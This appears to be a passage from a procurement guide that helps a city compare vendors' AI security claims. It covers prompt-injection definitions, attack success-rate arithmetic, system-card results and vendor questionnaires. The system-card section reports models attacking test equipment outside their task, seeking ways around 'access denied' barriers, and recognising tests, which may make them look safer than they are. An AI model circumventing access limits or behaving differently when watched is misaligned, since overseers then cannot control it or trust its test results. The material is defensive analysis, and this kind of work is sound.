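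If the city asks the vendors of products B and C for test results "against the OWASP Top 10", they may use different lists, or different editions of the same list. In April 2026 the *AI Cyber Glossary* from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body, summarised the LLM list then in force, which ranked supply chain risk third and excessive agency sixth. OWASP released a new edition on 4 August, according to SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds*, and excessive agency is now third. A vendor that reports passing its tests for "OWASP risk 3" could therefore mean either supply chain risk or excessive agency, so a form should give the name of each risk.

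The term "artificial intelligence" is also changing. In September 2026 an executive order directed US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead. NIST renamed its overlay project in October, and a fraud score like product A's now falls under the heading "predictive SI". NIST did not change its older publications, so a vendor that quotes documents from before and after the order will seem to be describing two technologies. Definitions in the US government's AI contract clause have been changing too.

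### Which product is an agent?

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 has one of the broadest definitions of an agent. In the version that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses, an agent is any "automated entity" that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts to achieve goals, which arguably includes a thermostat. Vassilev and colleagues restrict the word to software that takes "self-directed actions in service of a larger, externally-specified goal". FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, adds that agents can act without human supervision and work without predefined rules.

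HSCC treats a system's independence from people as separate from whether it is agentic. It describes agentic AI as planning and carrying out a sequence of actions "with varying levels of human oversight between steps". HSCC notes that an agentic system may not be fully autonomous, and that some autonomous systems may not be agentic.

Product C is agentic under HSCC's definition, even though it must wait for an employee's approval before it makes some changes. Its vendor could use FINRA's description to argue that it is not an agent, because a person supervises the actions that matter most. FINRA's example of an agent reads an email, queries internal databases and writes a response, which is close to what product B does with an employee's question. The vendors could therefore tell the city that product B is an agent and product C is not, although only product C can change a resident's record.

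HSCC's terms for human oversight would be more useful to the city than any of these definitions. With a "human in the loop", a person must approve an output before anyone or anything acts on it. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Vendors could describe either arrangement as human oversight. In product C, a human in the loop would stop a false change of bank details, while a human on the loop might only be able to reverse it after the money had gone. The city can use a form to ask the vendor to list each action the product can take and say which arrangement applies.

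### One attack under several names

Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as "the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt" written by someone more trusted. They call it indirect when the attacker controls something the model reads, such as an email or a web page, instead of typing to the model. In SC Media's shorter description, "user input alters an LLM's intended behavior". Read literally, this description leaves out the main threat to product C, because the strangers who email the benefits office are not the product's users.

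In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its makers trained it to refuse. HSCC distinguishes this from prompt injection because it targets the model's safety controls. But HSCC's fuller definition of prompt injection covers any manipulated prompt that bypasses a model's intended behaviour and leads to unauthorised actions or leaked data, which would include some jailbreaks.

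Suppose the vendor of product B reports 1,000 "prompt injection" tests with 39 successful attacks, a rate of 3.9%. The tests might consist of 900 jailbreaks, of which 9 worked, and 100 documents with hidden instructions, of which 30 worked. The city cares much more about the documents, but it can't tell from the combined figure that 30% of those attacks worked.

The vendor of product C might not use the term "prompt injection". The security company Aikido says that OWASP's agent list covers indirect prompt injection under the heading "agent goal hijack". Akamai, another security company, notes that OWASP widened its definition of prompt injection in the 2026 list for LLM applications, so this year's results may cover attacks that last year's did not. The city can avoid this problem by describing an event in which someone without authority over the product puts text where the model will read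 it, and the product then does something its operator did not want.

### Robustness with and without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues define robustness as the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy, and do not cover ordinary failures such as inaccuracy. HSCC's wider definition covers a model's ability to keep performing on "new, noisy, or adversarial data". The EU AI Act nearly reverses the first definition. It requires high-risk systems to be robust mainly against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and treats resistance to attackers as part of cybersecurity.

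A vendor that tests product A on claims with typing mistakes has therefore tested its robustness as the EU defines it, and partly as HSCC does, but not as the NIST taxonomy does. Vendors who write "robust" on a form may thus mean different things, and none of these definitions includes a pass mark. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately don't recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use.

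### When an authorised agent causes harm

"Incident" is the hardest of the four words to define for agents. In March 2026 NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on how to secure agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions are in FISMA, the US law on federal information security, and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to incident response.

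One part of FISMA's definition of an incident covers events that jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority". Suppose product C misreads an honest email and overwrites 300 residents' addresses. That part may not apply, because the city gave the agent permission to edit addresses and nobody broke in. If a stranger's email tricked the agent into making the same changes, the stranger would have no authority to make them. But the logs would still show an authorised account making changes of a permitted kind, so staff looking for break-ins could easily miss the attack.

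The second part of FISMA's definition covers violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. This partly answers the two companies' objection, because a federal agency could write a policy on what its agent may do, and any breach would then be an incident. But how well this worked would depend on each agency's policy, and a policy written for employees may not cover software that edits records by itself. FISMA doesn't govern a city's benefits office, though a vendor might borrow its definition when answering the city's form.

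HSCC solves the problem by defining a second kind of event, the "adverse AI event", in which AI contributes to harming a patient, puts a patient at risk or comes close to causing harm. An event can qualify without an attacker, but if an attack does cause harm, a hospital may log it as both an adverse AI event and a cybersecurity event. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act also needs no attacker, but it must lead to a grave result, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, so a near miss would not count.

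These differences affect how the city would interpret a vendor's history. One vendor of email agents might count only attacks and report no incidents last year. A competitor that counts every unwanted change, including those employees caught in time, might report 40. The second vendor could have the safer product and better monitoring. SC Media notes that OWASP ranks prompt injection first despite a relatively low number of recorded incidents. That number is hard to interpret because the usual definitions may exclude some cases.

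The city could ask the vendor to list every known event in the past year in which the product disclosed, changed or deleted something against a customer's wishes, even if the product had permission to do so. For each event, the vendor would say whether anyone attacked the product, whether harm followed and how many customers were using the product at the time. The city needs the customer count because a vendor with 500 customers will normally have more events to report than one with five.

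### Shared vocabularies for banks and hospitals

Two American industries have already tried to agree on their terms. In finance, the US Treasury published an AI Lexicon on 19 February 2026. The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* attributes difficulties in governing and overseeing AI to inconsistent terminology. Two groups produced the lexicon together, drawing its definitions from academic work, government resources and existing standards. One group represents more than 70 organisations, including JPMorganChase and Mastercard, and the other consists of 18 federal and state regulators, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*.

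The lexicon concentrates on common terms that "have a specific meaning in the context of AI use in the ..." (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). The law firm ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) names five of them: hallucination, prompt injection, guardrails, AI governance and third-party AI risk. An earlier report on AI in finance, which MeriTalk quoted, objected to "hallucination" because the word wrongly suggests that a system means what it says.

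The lexicon is optional, does not control the meaning of regulations or private contracts, and does not represent official Treasury views. ZwillGen still expects people to cite it as evidence of reasonable practice, and thinks its definitions could reduce ambiguity in vendor questionnaires. ZwillGen warns against pasting them into a contract unchanged, because a definition that helps colleagues understand each other may not allocate liability sensibly. A buyer that wants to use a definition has to write it into its own form and check that it suits the product.

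HSCC published its glossary in April 2026 for clinical, operational, compliance and technical staff. Many entries have a basic and an advanced definition, and some add an everyday comparison, such as likening a bill of materials for AI to a nutrition label. The glossary is strongest on agents, human oversight and failures in clinical work. It also defines "embedded AI", which can arrive through a software update without a separate purchase, much like the AI features that states acquire when they renew old contracts.

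HSCC's coverage of attacks is less complete. Its glossary has entries for data poisoning, prompt injection, jailbreaking and several attacks on confidential data, but none for evasion or backdoors. Evasion is the most likely way for fraudsters to attack a fraud detection system, which HSCC gives as an example of "algorithmic AI", its term for systems like product A. The glossary also does not separate direct from indirect prompt injection, a distinction that matters a great deal for product C.

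A vendor that sells the same assistant to a bank and a hospital now has two vocabularies to follow, and there are others. AICPA, the American accountants' association, has its own *Glossary of AI Terms* (2026) and acknowledges that definitions vary. A lexicon from CDAO, the US defence department's digital and AI office, cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which NIST has since updated. EU and US experts have also compiled a joint list of terms, which NIST hosts. Each glossary can help the people who share it, but a city that buys from vendors in many industries can't assume they all use the same one.

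### Three honest answers to one question

Imagine that the city asks all three vendors, "Has the system been tested for robustness?" The following answers and figures are invented.

All three vendors answer yes, each citing a different test. The vendor of product A deleted or garbled a tenth of the fields in 5,000 past claims, and the model's accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%. For product B, testers tried 500 jailbreaks, and the model refused 490 of them (98%). The vendor of product C gave the agent 1,000 badly written emails, some with missing attachments, and the agent completed 970 of the tasks correctly (97%).

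All three vendors used a defensible meaning of "robustness", but the 89% is the share of claims scored correctly, the 98% is the share of attacks refused and the 97% is the share of tasks completed. Only the vendor of product B tested against an attacker, and it may have tested the developer's model without its own document search. None of the vendors tested what worries the city most: claims that fraudsters had designed to score low for product A, requests for forbidden files for product B, and emails containing instructions for the agent for product C.

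A better question names the attacker, the harmful result and the evidence:

"Suppose someone with only the access of [a benefit claimant] deliberately tries to make the product [give a fraudulent claim a score too low for review]. How many such attempts did you make against the complete product, in the version you are offering us, and how many succeeded? Who ran the test, and could they adjust their attempts after seeing the results?"

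The city changes the words in brackets for each product and leaves the rest alone. It might then receive these answers, again invented.

| Product | Attacker | Harmful result | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Benefit claimant | Fraudulent claim scores too low for review | 400 | 60 (15%) |
| B | Employee | Assistant reveals text from a file the employee may not open | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) |
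| C | Anyone who can send an email | Agent changes a record without the required approval | 300 | 0 |

The last column now has the same meaning in every row. The city can use the answers to decide where to add checks, rather than to choose between the three products, which do different jobs. If fraudsters submit 200 manipulated claims a year and they resemble those in the test, about 30 will escape review. The city might then have investigators also review a random sample of low-scoring claims.

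The city cannot conclude from these figures that product C resists attack better than product B. If such attacks really worked 1% of the time against product C, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The zero measured for product C is therefore compatible with a true success rate of nearly 1%, which is higher than the 0.5% measured for product B.

This calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, but real attackers look for whatever works. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that filings from two American policy institutes cited evidence that attacks adapted to a defence bypassed protections against injection and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. If the vendor's testers used a fixed list of old attacks, zero successes would be weak evidence of security. Counting attempts also doesn't measure the harm from each success,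 which might be a few hundred dollars lost to a missed fraud or a leaked legal opinion that the city can't take back.

### Three designs for the form

One vocabulary and one set of questions for all AI would be the simplest design, with a single document for vendors to learn and no need for buyers to classify products, but they would be hard to fit to every product. Definitions that cover every product tend to be as broad as ISO's definition of an agent, and narrower ones leave products out. NIST's two lists of attacks suggest the same difficulty, since they share only five of their 23 different codes. A form limited to those five would omit evasion and prompt injection, but if it included all 23, the vendor of a fraud score would have to answer questions about attacks on chatbots.

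A second design has a common core and an additional module for each type of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes a roughly similar approach, in which an overlay tailors a general baseline of controls. Consumer Reports uses this design on a small scale in its criteria for financial products. For example, every product must encrypt user data, and those with language models must also be tested against OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications.

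Most of the industry seems to favour extending current frameworks with material for agents, which Wallsten and Oh Lam found was the most common position in the NIST filings. They also describe a recurring argument that agents differ in kind from both chatbots and ordinary software, partly because they act over many steps on delegated authority. EFR, a European finance industry group, likewise calls the risks of agents a distinct class, citing unauthorised use of tools and errors that cascade rapidly. A module lets specialists ask about such problems in detail without burdening the vendor of product A.

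Modules require someone to decide what type a product is. With definitions as loose as those above, a vendor could call its agent an assistant and complete the easier module. Modules also take time to write. NIST released the concept paper for its overlays in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). In October 2026 its project page still described the five use cases as proposed.

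Modules can also affect competition. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a standard built around one technical design helps companies whose products already match it. Their example is digital identities for agents, where several companies want NIST to adopt their own approach. They think the market is too fragmented at present for any company to dominate the process, but they expect even a voluntary standard to become part of procurement rules and insurance. In a module for agents, asking which identity system a product uses could favour one approach, but asking how the city can revoke the agent's access would not.

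In the third design, vendors describe a product's properties instead of its type: what data it reads, whose text it treats as trusted and what it can do. The Boston Consulting Group's filing, as summarised by Wallsten and Oh Lam, supports this approach for agents by shifting the focus from what a model can generate to what a system may execute.

| Question | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
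| Whose text or data reaches the model? | Claimants | Employees and the authors of the files it searches | Anyone who emails the office |
| Does it learn from the city's data? | Yes, every year | Only if the developer trains on the city's text | Only if the developer trains on the emails |
| What can it do without approval? | Put claims in order for review | Show text to an employee | Make the changes that the city has not reserved for staff |

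Property questions work best when bidders offer different technology for the same job. For the benefits office, one bidder might propose an agent, another a language model that drafts changes for employees to make, and a third a predictive model that only sorts emails into queues. Under a modular system, they would complete different forms. If they answered property questions instead, the city would see at once that only the agent can edit a record by itself, and could ask whether the time it saves justifies the risk.

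However, these questions are too general to reveal every risk. An expert could infer from the answer to "What data does it read?" that fraudsters might poison product A's yearly training data, but a procurement officer may not. The city would also learn little about whether someone had planted a backdoor in a model before the vendor bought it.

It is probably best to ask about the product's properties first and let the answers determine which detailed questions follow. If a language model receives text from strangers, the vendor reports tests in which such text contained hidden instructions. If the product learns from the city's data, the vendor explains how it would detect false examples. If the product can change records, the vendor lists the changes that need approval and explains what enforces that requirement. This keeps the detail of separate modules but gives vendors less room to choose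 the easiest one. The city still depends on truthful answers, but it can more easily check whether a product edits records than decide whether the product is an agent.

Answers about properties are also easier to keep up to date. If an update lets product B's assistant send emails, the answer to "What can it do without approval?" clearly changes, even though people could disagree about whether the assistant has become an agent. The vendor would then have to answer the questions about actions that it skipped the first time.

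## Reading the model developer's security disclosures

The vendors of products B and C can describe their own software, but they and the city depend on the underlying model's developer for information about how well the model resists attack.

Leading developers publish a system card with each major model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Products often run on older models, so a buyer may need an earlier card. If the vendor of product C built its agent on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the city should read OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

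Cards also change after publication. Nineteen days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and corrected some health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. The city should save a dated copy of the card with each bid so it can later show what it relied on.

### Protecting the public from users, and users from attackers

Much of a system card is about misuse, in which a customer tries to get the model's help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The city is worried instead about outsiders manipulating a model that its employees use properly.

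The two kinds of protection are easy to confuse. OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore monitors all of the model's tool use and makes the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These measures protect the public from OpenAI's customers. They do little to stop a stranger's email from getting an agent to change a resident's address, although the monitoring might catch an agent that behaves very strangely.

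Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards, treats them as one model for most purposes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He explains that they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos. If the vendor of product B says its assistant runs on "Claude 5.2", the city should ask which one it means. But neither set of safeguards determines which personnel files an employee may open, so the vendor's own access controls matter more here.

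OpenAI tests Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in two ways. The first test uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not just learned to recognise attacks it had seen before. In the second test, attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their approach to its answers. The model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. OpenAI ran both tests without the additional filters it uses in production, so the results measure the resistance of the model alone.

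A newer model can do worse on security tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found lower jailbreak resistance in both GPT-6.2 models and partly compensated by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests. A vendor that moves its product to the latest model may therefore make the product less secure without changing its own code.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report on prompt injection

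OpenAI reports two results for indirect prompt injection, the main threat to product C. In its internal test, an automated attacker called GPT-Red hid instructions in material that the model read. Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. The second test, run with the security company Gray Swan, used 1,810 attacks selected from two rounds of Gray Swan's 2026 attack arena. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

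A buyer needs to know who attacked, how the tester counted successes and which safeguards were on. The Astra card contains several combinations.

| Test of Astra | Attacker | What the score counts | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal injection test | GPT-Red, automated | Average resistance per query | Not stated with the result | 99.79% resisted |
| Gray Swan injection test | 1,810 selected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | On | 8.5% succeeded |
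| Fixed jailbreaks | Prompts written by attacker models | Share refused | Production filters off | Better than earlier models |
| Conversational jailbreaks | Attackers who adapt | Resisting every attempt in the budget | Production filters off | Better than earlier models |
| Office tasks | None, but confusing instructions and permissions | Share with a harmful outcome | With and without a confirmation policy | 3.0% with, 3.4% without |

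*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, notes that Anthropic's recent models have also become more resistant to indirect injection. It adds that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it cannot verify. This would matter a great deal for an agent like product C, since a fraudster could write in an email, "My caseworker has already approved this change." The city would want the records system to check for the approval itself, whatever the email claims.

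### From one attempt to a hundred

Attackers can try more than once, so even a 1% success rate can give them a good chance of succeeding. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, as in the calculation for product C's 300 failed attacks, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

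| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (Astra in OpenAI's internal test) | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

Sending emails costs almost nothing, so a fraudster could easily make a thousand attempts on product C. Based on the table, at least one would almost certainly succeed, even against a model that resists 99% of attacks. The formula is only a rough guide, though, because real attempts are not independent.

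One reason is that some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose a model resists every attack on 95 out of 100 tasks and gives way 20% of the time on the other five. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one task at random and attacks it 100 times will succeed only about 5% of the time, because repeated attempts never work on the 95 resistant tasks. An attacker who attacks each task once has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). After finding a weak task, the attacker can keep attacking it and succeed about once every five attempts.

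Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show this pattern. In November 2025 the company reported results from a Gray Swan test in which attacks worked 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63.0% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%, so some targets evidently resisted attack regardless of the number of attempts.

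The real risk can also be higher than the formula gives, because attackers may learn about the defence from each failure, and people share techniques that work. An email that works against product C in one city will probably work in every other city using the same version, so the risks to the vendor's customers are not independent either.

### Why headline rates cannot be compared

OpenAI's two injection results for Astra differ considerably. The internal test's failure rate of 0.21% per query would become about 3% over 15 independent attempts, but Gray Swan's figure was 8.5%. The failure rate also fell by a factor of 18 in the internal test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but by a factor of only about three in Gray Swan's. A likely explanation is that OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers of the GPT-Red type, so the internal test resembles Astra's training. Gray Swan's result is probably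 the better guide to how Astra would perform against an unfamiliar attacker.

Comparing two developers is harder still. OpenAI's 8.5% and Anthropic's 33.6% don't show that Astra is four times as secure as Opus 4.5. Gray Swan supplied both tests, but one figure is for 15 attempts and the other for 10, the attacks come from different years, and the models are almost a year apart. OpenAI warns against comparing its results even with those in its own earlier cards, because its policies, datasets and grading methods keep changing.

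Safeguards can make more difference than the choice of model. In the office tasks, OpenAI gave models a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's overall rate barely changed, but its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. OpenAI's users get this policy by default. The vendor of product C may write its own instructions instead, so the city should ask whether the vendor kept the policy and what results it got in its own tests.

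Models also increasingly recognise tests, which complicates the results. Anthropic had an automated judge score transcripts of its tests from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems fair, because if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use, and a buyer cannot correct for that without an estimate of the difference.

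### Model weights and known incidents

Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could rehearse attacks on product C without the developer being able to monitor them. The stolen model would not contain the city's files unless someone had trained it on them, so the theft of weights is a less direct danger to most buyers than a break-in at the vendor.

Developers usually describe how they protect weights without measuring how well the protection works. OpenAI reports that it encrypts Astra's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, and has tightened access to them. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A buyer can't tell from such lists whether a skilled thief would get past the protections. Publishing much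 more detail could help the thief, so an outside examiner's opinion would be more useful than a longer list.

Attackers can also imitate a model by training another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI strengthened its defences against distillation for GPT-6.2. These defences mostly protect OpenAI's business.

Known incidents can be hard to find in a system card. OpenAI refers several times to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but gives its full account in a separate technical report. The incident mainly involved difficult problems from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Afterwards, OpenAI introduced strict controls on training and testing, and built a test of whether its models would attack systems outside their assigned task.

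In ExploitGym, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second text, easier to retrieve, in the equipment running the test. A well-behaved model should leave that text alone. GPT-5.6 Sol, run at its highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, seriously attacked the equipment 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult challenges and cannot show that Astra would respect every limit.

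A less dramatic test in the same card is more relevant to the city. OpenAI put models in office settings where they met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off its other controls. Even so, the result is another reason for the records database, rather than the model, to enforce the wait for an employee's approval.

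An incident can change a developer's overall assessment of risk, as happened at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) described the risk from misaligned behaviour by the company's most capable generally available model, Fable 5, as very low. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment to "low" for newer models, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. A city that read only the September rating might find it reassuring and not realise that it had worsened.

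### How complete is developers' documentation?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish unusually detailed cards. Three surveys give a wider picture, and all of them found large gaps.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their data, models and effects on the world. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to harder indicators and the addition of new companies, so the same developers didn't necessarily become more secretive by that amount. Companies earn points for disclosing a fact whether or not it is good news, so a high score means that a buyer has information to review, but it doesn't directly measure security.

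*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what the city needs for product C. It examined 30 widely used agents, relying mainly on public information, and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card of their own. Many of the agents run on OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models that do have cards. A buyer of such an agent can therefore read hundreds of test results for the model but none for the product, even though the product supplies the tools and permissions that make an agent dangerous.

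Even where documentation exists, it is hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section headings in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A buyer who searches several cards for the same word will miss much of the relevant information.

The three researchers then had language models score the documentation of 50 models against a list of 23 topics, with extra weight for safety. xAI was among the leaders at roughly 80%, although it came joint last in the Transparency Index. The two studies used different questions, documents and weightings. The gap between xAI's results is a good reason not to shortlist a vendor on the basis of its developer's transparency score. The headings are firmer evidence than the scores, since counting them requires less judgement.

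### What EU law requires and who sees it

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to disclose different amounts of information to regulators, firms that build on the model and the public. The developer must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. It must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties, which are heavier for high-risk systems. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

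Developers of models with systemic risk have more duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which shows which items are meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model.

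| Information | Regulators | Firms building on the model | Final buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, types of input and output, licence, how to integrate the model | On request | Yes | If the developer publishes it or the vendor passes it on |
| Type and origin of training data | On request | Yes | Public summary of training content |
| Reasons for design choices, computing power used in training | On request | No | No |
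| Attack tests and risk assessment for models with systemic risk | Yes, in a separate report | No automatic right | A summary in some cases |
| Serious incidents involving those models | Yes | No automatic right | No |

This is a common form for developers. Its headings cover the model's general properties, distribution, use, training, data, computing power and energy, but none is about attacks. The vendor of product B could receive a complete form and still not know how often prompt injection works against the model.

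Firms that build on a model may ask the developer for further information they need to understand it, and the Code normally gives the developer 14 days to reply. The city has no such right as an ordinary customer. If a European city's IT department built an assistant on the model, it would generally count as one of these firms and could ask the developer directly. Otherwise, it is best to ask the vendor whether it has received the form and what else it requested. A vendor that sells in Europe and has never asked for the documentation probably hasn't studied its model's limits very carefully.

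The Code requires a developer to send the AI Office its first report on an incident within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, is five days. The city might hear about the same breach weeks later from a newspaper, unless its contract requires the vendor to tell it.

### Public or confidential?

Public disclosure lets outsiders find problems that a buyer would miss. The city's one security specialist is unlikely to ask how a score for evaluation awareness relates to a model's behaviour, but cheema asked this within days of the release of Mythos 5.2. Publication also makes it harder for a developer to give one customer a favourable account and another a franker one.

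The main drawback of public disclosure is that developers may say less. A company that admits a decline in jailbreak resistance gives its competitors a selling point. Candour earns some credit, as when Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for plainly reporting the GPT-6.2 decline, but most customers don't read such reviews. Confidential reports can include information that shouldn't be public, such as working attacks, unfixed weaknesses and details of how a developer guards its weights.

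A developer can keep usable attacks confidential and still publish the number of attempts, the type of attacker, the safeguards in use and the version tested, as a vendor can in its answers on the common form. A success rate means very little without these details.

The developer may tell the vendor of product C about a weakness in confidence, and the city would then connect the agent to its records without knowing about it. A developer could avoid this by also giving vendors a short summary to share with customers that states what an attacker could achieve and which permissions to restrict until the weakness is fixed.

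## Questioning the vendor: questionnaires and fact sheets

A system card covers the model but not what a vendor has built around it, so the city must ask the vendor about the rest of the product. It can borrow from several standard questionnaires, most of which began as forms for ordinary software and cloud services and now include questions about AI. It can also use the GovAI FactSheet, which public agencies wrote specifically for AI. Researchers have examined how vendors complete the FactSheet, and their results are a reason not to rely on written answers alone.

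### The standard questionnaires

Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, publishes the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG). The buyer chooses a short version, a longer one or its own selection of questions, and the vendor fills it in. Shared Assessments launched a web edition in March 2026 but let vendors keep answering in a spreadsheet. The web edition's product page, *SIG EV Questionnaire*, lists AI as one of 21 subject areas but does not give the number of AI questions. A one-year corporate licence costs $7,000, which is a lot for a city buying three products.

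The AI changes in the 2026 SIG questionnaire mostly concern how a vendor manages AI. The main change is a link to the management standard ISO 42001, which Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook* presents as a way to assess a supplier's fairness, transparency and accountability. Mitratech, which licenses the questionnaire, adds in *SIG 2026* that AI governance is now a standard requirement. A vendor with excellent governance in this sense can still sell an agent that is vulnerable to deceptive emails from strangers.

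SIG includes yes-or-no questions but doesn't specify the right answers. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment*, a software manual, tells buyers to decide those for themselves, which takes some knowledge of the product. For example, the city would expect product A's vendor to say that it trains its model on the city's data, because the fraud score learns from past decisions, but the same answer would be alarming for product B, which reads personnel files.

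The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, offers a questionnaire entirely about AI products, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which came out in June. Vendors use it to assess themselves against the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a list of security measures, and it has a section for justifying the answers with evidence. One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" An older version of the parent questionnaire for cloud services, the Alliance's *Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) v3.1* (2020), consisted of similar yes-or-no questions.

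According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the new questionnaire has 320 questions and the matrix has 247 controls. Thirteen of the controls, about 5%, belong to a category for model security, which covers poisoning, prompt injection and the protection of weights. That figure understates how much of the matrix covers AI, since other categories also contain AI controls, including another on prompt injection. But the matrix also includes everything in the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, so a vendor spends much of its time on familiar subjects such as data centres and staff.

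The matrix is more useful for dividing up responsibility. It has separate guidance for the model's provider, the application's provider, the cloud company, the customer and any company that connects these services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) would apply to the vendor of product B, which builds an application on another company's model. Under the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the city, as the customer, should review the vendor's audit reports for gaps that matter to its own use and follow up on whether the vendor has fixed serious problems.

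The city should also check which version of the AI‑CAIQ a vendor has answered. The Cloud Security Alliance's instructions for vendors, *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025), date from last October and cover version 1.0.2.

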